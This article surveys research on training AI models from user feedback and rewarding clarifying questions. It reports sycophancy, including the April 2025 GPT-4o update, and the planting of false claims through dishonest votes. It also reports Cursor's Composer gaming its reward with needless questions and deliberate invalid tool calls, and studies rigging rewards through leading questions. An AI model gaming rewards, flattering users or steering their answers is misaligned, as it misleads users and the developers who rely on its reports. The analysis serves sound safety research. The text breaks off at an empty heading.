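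In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Some harm became apparent only later, if at all. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately. In a similar number, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them at the end of the chat. A thumbs up given during either kind of conversation would mark it as a success.

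Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies much as a reward model does. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The study doesn't show that Claude learned any of this from users' ratings. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

Models tend to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic replies made people more trusting of the model, more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

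Agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people prefer agreeable replies even when the user is wrong. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
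| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like flattery. But the overall average hides a large preference for agreement with invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble people who click thumbs up or down in a chat app.

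### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

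The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable replies. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

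Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the New York Times later reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when tests showed users kept coming back.

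The user test was a weak safeguard because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the new reward had trained the model to win approval by agreeing with people, a test that measured approval would have shown this as an improvement.

The incident is evidence that a widely used model can become more sycophantic after its developer gives users' approval more weight. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that left them out.

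It is even weaker evidence about written feedback, which OpenAI's accounts don't mention as a cause. Comments might have helped. "Thanks, the code runs now" and "Thanks for taking my side" could both accompany a thumbs up, but only the first describes a result that the user has checked. However, someone who enjoys flattery will probably write a flattering comment too, and in τ²-bench the customers' written thanks were sincere, clear and mostly undeserved.

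### Defenses

Some users vote dishonestly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single ordinary user's dishonest votes can plant false claims in a model trained on user feedback. They tested models with openly available weights, so it is unclear how well commercial developers' private safeguards would prevent this. They call for better ways to clean feedback data and for training methods that tolerate bad votes.

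Filters based on all of a user's ratings, such as those Meta tested against trolls, can remove some of these votes. Training can also limit how much any small set of votes changes the model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most earlier methods for training robustly on a fixed set of preferences were designed for random errors or shifts in the data. Its methods are meant to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences, including ones an attacker has chosen. They wouldn't have protected the customer service model, because nobody there was lying and most of the accepted lessons were wrong.

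Asking users for feedback after they know the outcome can help with honest mistakes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop in which the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer couldn't. After training on ratings given at the end of the chat, one model falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had this resolution. The researchers' alternative was to have another model simulate what happens after the purchase, and to ask for feedback only then.

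Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. True benefit was −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise it was between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cheaper products.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
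| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Ratings at the end of the chat would therefore have given the developer no reason to prefer the better one.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate. As long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, training doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. The outcomes still have to bear some relation to reality, which was easy to arrange in a shop with a complete list of product features, but no such list exists for advice on whether to leave a partner. A language model supplied the feedback used in training, so the study tested the finished chatbots on people but didn't test collecting feedback from them.

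Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend that developers check which kinds of claims people prefer to hear agreement on, then rebalance the data they already have so that training doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics are good. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also inspect replies to the kinds of users that appeared in training, since general tests didn't reveal that the model was targeting certain users.

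Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The strict reader may have ignored so much that the model had too few lessons to keep its skills. Kongsilp also suggests learning from what customers do later, such as returning a product or canceling a booking. A return involves no politeness, and it can reveal a problem the customer didn't notice at first. But some people keep shoes in the wrong size because returning them is a nuisance.

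## Training models to ask useful clarifying questions

A customer who returns the wrong shoes gives the shop useful feedback, but a clarifying question could have prevented the mistake and taken only a few seconds of the customer's time. To train a model to ask such questions, developers need a way to score them. This is difficult because a question's benefit appears only in the reply that follows.

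### What an answer is worth

Decision theory offers a definition. The value of a question is the best expected outcome after the answer minus the best expected outcome without it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from this form of it:

value = E over answers [ max over replies of E(benefit | conversation, answer) ] − max over replies of E(benefit | conversation),

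where E stands for an average weighted by probability.

Suppose the chatbot estimates a 30% chance that the school bans nuts. The walnut cake is worth 10 to the parent if nuts are allowed and 0 if they aren't, while the sponge is worth 8 either way. Without asking, the chatbot's best choice is the sponge, because the walnut cake is worth only 7 on average. If it asks first, it can offer the walnut cake when nuts are allowed and the sponge when they aren't, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The question is therefore worth 9.4 − 8 = 1.4.

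If the chance of a ban were 1%, the walnut cake would be worth 9.9 on average without asking, and asking would add only 0.08. Asking about the color of the parent's kitchen would add nothing, because no answer would change the recipe.

The value of asking a question is never negative, since a model that uses answers well can ignore a useless one. A reward based only on the final reply therefore gives a model no reason to avoid needless questions, so developers have to penalize questions or limit their number.

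Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied the idea to technical help forums. In their example, a user of the Ubuntu operating system wants help configuring environment variables, which are settings that programs read. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is useful, but knowing the make of their wifi card is unlikely to help. Asking whether they run a specific version on a specific type of processor is also poor, because a "no" reveals very little.

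Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 forum posts, each with a question from another user and the original poster's answer, and trained a neural network on about 61,700 of them. For a new post, the network chose among ten questions taken from similar posts. It estimated how likely each answer was and how complete the post would be with that answer, then ranked the questions by average completeness, weighting each answer by its likelihood.

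Experts who judged the candidate questions agreed little on which was best, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on whether a question was acceptable, scoring 0.58. Half the posts had more than three questions that both experts considered acceptable. A model trained to copy the one question that someone actually asked would get no credit for asking other acceptable questions. Scoring a question by what happens after it is asked avoids this problem.

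### Judging a question after the answer

OpenAI told the labelers evaluating InstructGPT to count asking about a confusing request as helpful, and not to reward replies that assumed extra context. Labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, so these instructions could have mattered fairly often. But a request for a cake recipe that leaves out the nut ban isn't confusing, and a labeler would have no reason to think of the ban.

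Labelers also had to rank a clarifying question without seeing the conversation that would follow it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models so often guess what the user means. To a labeler, a complete answer based on a guess looks more useful than a question, unless the labeler interpreted the request differently.

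*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) scored a model's questions by how probable the resulting conversation made an ideal reply. GPT-4 generated 110 fictional people, including an astrophysicist in the Andes who enjoys sailing, and wrote an ideal reply for each of them to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. A model with 7 billion parameters received each request without a description of the person, and held ten short conversations with another model playing that person. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable, and trained the first model on its questions from that conversation and on its own final reply.

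After two rounds of training, the model wrote replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's 72% of the time. Much of this gain came from learning to use the answers, not just from asking better questions. When the original model wrote its replies using the trained model's conversations, its win rate rose to at most 57%.

The score also depended on what GPT-4 treated as a personal reply. GPT-4's interview advice for Zara compares unexpected questions to the mysterious letters she has been receiving. A clarifying question about her private life would probably have scored well, even though the answer would not help her in an interview.

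When Andukuri and colleagues left the final replies out of the training data, the model lost its ability to answer, and its win rate fell with each round. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies instead, it learned to make up facts about the user, because those replies contained facts that the conversation hadn't revealed. Its win rate ended at about 50%. Training the model on its own replies avoided both problems.

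Zhang and colleagues kept preference training but judged each reply by the final answers it led to. Several simulated users ask the same short factual question, each with a different answer in mind. The model can answer immediately or ask what they mean. If it asks, each user responds and gets a separate answer. Suppose an immediate answer is right for two of four users, while asking first leads to the right answer for three. The scores are 0.50 and 0.75, so the clarifying question is marked as better in the training data. Ties go to the immediate answer, which discourages needless questions.

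This method raised F1 by 4–5% compared with ordinary preference training across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. F1 here combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of users' expected answers that it found. The method also improved the models' decisions about when to ask by about 3%. These gains are modest, and both training and testing used simulated users.

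### Recovering the missing details of a picture

Pranav M R and colleagues created incomplete requests from photographs that people had described in great detail. A language model split each description into separate details, weighted each one by importance, and wrote a yes-or-no check for it. The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 details and had a model turn the rest into an ordinary request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign but not the black horse and buggy on it.

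The model in training, Qwen3-8B, then asks questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite plays a user who knows the full description but has instructions to answer only what is asked. At the end, Qwen3-8B writes a description for an image generator, and a judge checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is

total weight of the hidden details recovered / total weight of all the hidden details.

If three hidden details have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model recovers the first and third, the reward is (0.5 + 0.2) / 1 = 0.7. In training, the researchers gave every detail the same weight, which would make this reward 0.67. The choice of weights made little difference, and all 15 test conditions ranked in the same order either way.

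The researchers trained the model with a version of GRPO that compared 32 attempts at each request. If the model can easily guess a detail from the request, most attempts will include it, so including it gives no attempt much of an advantage. In training, the model had to ask as many questions as there were hidden details, unless the user stopped first, so it could gain by asking better questions but not by asking more.

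The researchers trained one version with patient users, who answered everything, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point. An impatient user's chance of answering at most b of B questions was (b/B)^1.5. With nine questions, that gives a 19% chance of answering three or fewer and a 54% chance of answering six or fewer. These are the shares of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new pictures:

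| Test | Before training | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Free to stop, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Free to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

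With patient users and a fixed number of questions, the estimated gain was 50.6 percentage points. The first row shows that training hardly improved the model's guesses, so nearly all of the gain came from the conversation. Training with impatient users, which could teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first, gave no clear advantage, even in tests with such users.

When the models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions, even though they were allowed up to twice as many as there were hidden details. With patient users, the version trained with patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than in the fixed test, and the other version asked 4.8 fewer. Across both kinds of user, recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. A likely reason is that training fixed the number of questions in advance, so the models were never trained to decide when to stop.

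### Seventy-six people and their photographs

The same researchers then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan beforehand. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then tried to recreate the photograph from the assistant's description. Each person did three rounds with the original Qwen3-8B and three with the version trained with patient users, in random order. The results cover 76 people and 456 rounds.

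| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original than the participant's first prompt did, on a scale where identical items score 1. The trained model roughly doubled this gain while asking fewer questions and taking less time. This is good evidence that skills a model learns from simulated users can also work with real people.

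The improvement is small in absolute terms, however, and nobody asked participants whether they preferred the new images. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, whereas someone who wants a picture for a party invitation may not yet know what should be in the background and could find a question about it harder to answer. The researchers also relaxed one of their preregistered exclusion rules, which affected three participants.

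The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer than the original model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The original model tended to ask narrow questions, such as what color some lanterns were. The trained model more often asked what specific details to include in part of the scene. People responded with full descriptions, so they answered fewer questions.

### Rewarding the answer's effect on a frozen model

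In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a model separately for asking a good question and for asking at the right time. Their method, CIGAsk, trains models mainly on questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, a past loss that a company can set against later taxes, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asks for more context, the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019 and answers correctly.

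The first part of the reward measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. The second part scores each clarifying question by its effect on a frozen model, one that training doesn't change:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's response) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it).

Suppose the frozen model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the user's response and 0.8 with it. The gain is the natural logarithm of 0.8 / 0.2, or 1.39 nats. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, giving the question a reward of 0.42. They also limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, so the reward for one question can range from −0.15 to 0.60.

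The information gain can't teach a model to ask if it never tries asking, so the third part of the reward depends on whether it asked at all:

| Query | Asked | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

This favors asking when in doubt. If the model thinks a query is ambiguous with probability p, asking earns 0.30p − 0.30(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.30p, so asking is better when p is above one third. If the model also earned 0.30 for not asking when a query is clear, the threshold would be one half. The calculation leaves out the other rewards and how training rescales them, so the real threshold may differ.

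Li and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 queries. F1 here measures how much the words in the final answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
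| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Same, with information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Same, with asking bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk, with both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

With a prompt alone, the model asked about clear queries more often than about ambiguous ones. The asking bonus did the most to correct this. Adding information gain to the bonus mainly improved what the model learned from its questions, raising F1 from 0.700 to 0.768 on queries where it had asked something.

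The model asks on 26% of clear queries, and only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 queries, it would ask questions on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. The same training worked better in this respect on Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774, so about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary.

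Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When the researchers reduced the asking bonus from 0.30 to 0.10, F1 fell to 0.702, below the 0.736 they got with no bonus. It is hard to see why a small bonus would be worse than none, so the scores probably vary by several points from run to run.

Both methods need information that developers seldom have for ordinary chats. CIGAsk needs a correct answer to each query and a label for whether the query is ambiguous, while the picture method needs a complete description of what the user wants. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own answers vary, which would remove the need for those labels.

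### Questions that earn reward without helping

The simplest way to exploit a reward for questions is to ask about everything. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make bookings with a reward that left this possibility open, because it did not penalize unnecessary questions. The model earned points for using the right format, with full marks only if its output contained both reasoning and a clarifying question. A language model also scored how relevant, clear and specific the question was.

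Even without the penalty, the model's success rate in their tests rose from 26% to 46%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Omitting the penalty did no obvious harm there, perhaps because many of the tasks required clarification. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that in other settings, omitting it could encourage reward hacking, with the model asking long or repetitive questions.

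A model trained against a weak judge can learn to ask needless questions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write realistic conversation, using a language model with 3 billion parameters to score its attempts. The model being trained learned to raise its score by adding superfluous clarifying questions, repeating what had just been said and writing very long replies. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training.

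CIGAsk's penalty for asking about clear queries targets this problem, but the 26% figure shows that the penalty doesn't eliminate it. In the experiment without the asking bonus and penalty, the model asked fewer questions, but the share that failed was about twice as large. Sometimes it wrote a question and then made up the user's answer, and sometimes it restated the query as a statement. A model can also ask questions to put off work that might earn a penalty, as the coding model Composer did, or word them to steer the user toward a convenient answer.

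Another weakness is that if the policy scores its own questions, changes in the policy can distort the scores. Suppose training makes the policy worse at answering without the user's response, so that the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.2 to 0.05, while the probability with the response stays at 0.8. The information gain doubles from 1.39 to 2.77 nats before any limit applies, although the question and the response are the same. Ordinary improvement can have the opposite effect, making the same question appear less useful as the policy gets better at guessing.

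Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the frozen model with the policy as it trained. F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous queries on which the model asked a question fell from 87% to 23%. Its average reward was also lower and rose less during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to inflate its own scores. The changing scorer probably made it harder to learn which questions were good. Freezing the scorer is therefore one of the better-supported safeguards, although this comparison too rests on single runs.

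### Simulated users who answer too well or too badly

All these training methods rely on user simulators because asking real people millions of practice questions would be impractical. If a simulator answers wrongly, training can penalize a good question. For example, if the model asks which expense the user means and the simulated user names the wrong one, the frozen model's probability for the correct answer might fall from 0.2 to 0.1, an information gain of −0.69 nats. The lower limit raises this to −0.5, so the question loses 0.15 points instead of 0.21, but training still discourages it.

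Li and colleagues compared three simulators to see how much this matters:

| Simulator used in training | F1 | Asked when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.783 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.677 | 46% |

Li and colleagues checked eight responses from each Qwen simulator by hand. All eight from the larger simulator matched what the user meant, but only one from the smaller simulator did. A developer therefore doesn't need the best available model to play the user, but does need one that reliably sticks to its role. CIGAsk's results still depend on cooperative simulated users, and the researchers note that they have yet to test it with noisier or human responses.

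If the simulator is too helpful, a model could just ask it for the solution. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in their tests by counting a conversation as a failure if the simulated user's response contained the expected answer. CIGAsk's simulator had instructions never to give numbers, to answer in under 20 words and to ask for a more specific question if the model's was vague.

In the picture experiment, the simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time. Pranav M R and colleagues audited 667 of its answers to the version of the model trained with patient users. Only 1% of the hidden details in those answers were unprompted by the question, but 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details. Most details came out when the model asked about a topic, such as the background, without naming a specific property. The researchers conclude that the model recovered details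 largely by asking for them.

That seems fair, but the model had also learned to get around the limit of one detail per answer by asking broad questions. The same language model played the user and carried out the audit, so the audit could have missed some of that model's mistakes. The study with people is a stronger check, and broad questions worked there too, though they led to longer answers.

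A model may also adapt to the patterns of one simulated user, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls user-simulator hacking. In its experiment, one agent trained with a simulator that varied its wording very little, and another trained with a more varied simulator. The first agent's reward rose faster and higher, but its performance deteriorated in tests that included a different model as the user. The second agent held up better.

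Andukuri and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their model's win rate was 72% with the simulator it had trained with, but 65% and 62% with two others. The other simulators may have been worse at imitating people, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had adapted too closely to the first. The researchers recommend training with several simulators. Zhang and colleagues used different simulators for training and testing, which helps reveal this problem but doesn't prevent it.

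Even an accurate and varied simulator can mispredict when people lose patience. The simulated impatient users in the picture experiment were no more likely to stop after a good conversation than after a bad one, but real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

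Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose training the simulators themselves to be more realistic in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. A language model judges how hard it is to tell a simulated response from one the real user could have written, given that user's history, and the simulator is trained to make this harder. It doesn't have to reproduce the user's exact words, which makes sense because the same person could have answered in many ways. But the simulator's quality depends on the judge, and a weak judge might accept simulated users who are far more patient and articulate than real ones.

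## Composer: a coding model that asked questions to avoid penalties

A company with enough users can train a model on their reactions instead of a simulator's. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with Composer, a model that reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method and two ways the model learned to exploit it.

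### Training on people at work

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. It can imitate a programmer's computer closely, but it finds the programmer much harder to imitate. It therefore adds a training loop that runs on live use:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor converts those responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights.
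3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users, and the loop starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed matters because the rewards are then based on replies from the version being trained, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is still noisy and that they need large batches to see progress.

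Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative, an edit persistence rate of 80% would rise to about 82%.

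Persistence can also rise because a model avoids risky edits. Suppose half of a model's edits have a 90% chance of persisting and the other half a 40% chance, for an average of 65%. If the model stopped attempting the risky half, its edits would persist 90% of the time, but users would get half as many edits.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager editing, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Composer had already learned a similar way to avoid penalties. Cursor used to discard examples with invalid tool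 calls (such as commands to read a file or run a program), so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It did this until Cursor began counting those calls as negative examples.

On hard requests, edits often earned negative rewards and questions did not, so training made questions more likely. This kind of reward hacking doesn't require the model to recognize that it would escape punishment, though Jackson and colleagues write as if it did.

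The account is Cursor's own, and it leaves out the reward formula, so nobody outside the company can check exactly what went wrong. A toy model can illustrate the problem, though it is not Cursor's formula. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the user would accept an edit with probability p, editing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

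This is negative when p, the probability of acceptance, is below 0.5, so the model asks a question instead. Any question earns 0, whether it is "Do you prefer tabs or spaces?" or one that would settle what the user wants.

The obvious remedy is to charge for questions. At a cost of 0.4, asking earns −0.4, and editing is better whenever 2p − 1 > −0.4, which means p > 0.3. The model now asks less, but the charge is the same for every question. Here are two requests on which an immediate edit has a 40% chance of acceptance:

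| | Chance of acceptance after the answer | Reward for editing now | Reward for asking, no cost | Reward for asking, cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | 95% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Useless question | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

The model asks both questions when there is no penalty and neither when there is one. On the first request, it then guesses with a 40% chance of success, when a short exchange would have raised that to 95%. Because the rewards are identical in both rows, no flat penalty can discourage one question without discouraging the other. Losing useful questions would hurt Cursor's business, because programmers' requests are often vague. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions have a median description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined.

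A better reward gives the question credit for the edit that follows. If the model always edits after the answer and the penalty for asking is 0.4, the useful question scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the useless one −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, compared with −0.2 for editing immediately. The model then asks only the useful question. A penalty of 0.4 still discourages some worthwhile questions, such as one that raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to 75%, because the gain is only 0.3. The penalty should therefore be close to the inconvenience to the user. Conversations that end at the question also need a penalty. If they count as 0 or are left out of the data, the model can still avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking something that makes the user give up.

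*SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) uses a similar trade-off to evaluate AI interviewers. An interview gains points for covering planned topics and discovering relevant new ones, and loses points for every question after the tenth. With the paper's weights, each of these later questions has to cover at least two-thirds of a planned topic, or one-third of a new one, to avoid lowering the score.

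The toy model doesn't reproduce everything Cursor describes. When questions carry no penalty, its shift toward them stops once all the remaining edits have at least a 50% chance of acceptance, whereas Composer's incentive never reversed. Raising the penalty for a rejected edit from 1 point to 3 would extend the shift, and the model would ask unless acceptance was more than 75% likely.

Cursor had used the same arithmetic on purpose in Tab, its autocomplete model, which suggests the next change as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion is then worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative,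 the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones fell. A reward of 0 for showing nothing makes sense in Tab because the programmer keeps typing, but someone who asks Composer for an edit and gets a needless question has to stop and answer it.

Cursor also tests how Composer 2 handles ambiguous prompts and whether it leaves code alone when a user only wants an answer. A model that asked about everything might do well on both tests, so a developer also needs to test it on clear requests where asking counts as a failure, like those in CIGAsk's training.

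In a long task, one needless question may barely affect the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single step. Cursor inserts a short written hint at the point where the model could have done better, then trains the model by self-distillation, with the hint in place of a user's follow-up message. Cursor used this method on coding style and communication, and it could presumably work on needless questions too.

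### Questions that shape their own answers

If a question gets credit for the later edit, the model can also earn reward without solving the user's problem. Suppose a user complains that a web page is slow, and a real fix has a 40% chance of acceptance. The model asks, "Would you like a loading animation, so that the wait feels shorter?" The user says yes, and the model writes an animation that has a 95% chance of acceptance but doesn't make the page faster. In the toy model, this question earns 0.5, the same as the useful question.

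Rewarding informative questions can avoid this when the correct answer is fixed in advance, as it was for CIGAsk. But a live user's request has no such answer, and the edit is judged partly by the user's reply to the question.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this kind of influence precisely. They study an agent that has to find out what its reward function is while it is already trying to maximize it. What it learns depends on its history, meaning everything it has done and observed. Its policy affects which histories are likely, so they calculate

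average learned reward function = sum over histories of P(history | policy) × (reward function learned from that history).

If this average depends on the policy, the learning process is riggable, because the agent can steer the process toward a reward that is easier to earn. In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the world determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal it.

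In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns 10 points for a child who should be a banker, and becoming a doctor earns 1 point for a child who should be a doctor. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

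The researchers also put such an agent in a small grid, where it had to walk to a parent to ask and then collect either money or a stethoscope. It learned by trial and error and lost 0.1 for each step. When only the mother would say "banker", the agent walked to her before collecting the money and finished with 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the same reward. It asked because its reward depended on her giving the answer, even though the answer was never in doubt. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its reward remained an even mix of the two careers, so it took the money and scored 4.9 under that mix. Under the reward both parents would have named, taking the money earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

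An agent can also manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap this so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each color still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the average is unchanged. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

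The match with Composer is loose, because a leading question changes the request that the edit has to satisfy, while Cursor's rule for scoring edits stays the same during a conversation. Still, the definition suggests checking whether a question's wording changes the answer. A developer could randomly give similar users either a neutral question or the model's own. If 30% chose the animation after the neutral question and 80% after the model's, the model's wording would account for most of the agreement.

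Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to fix the goal as what a person would have said if the agent had followed some default behavior. In the grid, this meant always using the mother's answer, whether or not the agent asked for it. For the slow page, it could mean judging the edit against the original complaint. This is hard to do in general because someone has to work out what the person would have said. The researchers also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and users of a coding assistant often change their instructions.

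Limiting what a model can say also limits its influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* links to a short post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, about a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. A bot that can send only a fixed request for the password finds out which users know it, but one that can write any message can tell everyone the password and then let them in. Restricting a coding assistant to a fixed list of questions would make this kind of exploit harder, but the list would leave out most of what programmers need to clarify.

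### Evidence of leading questions

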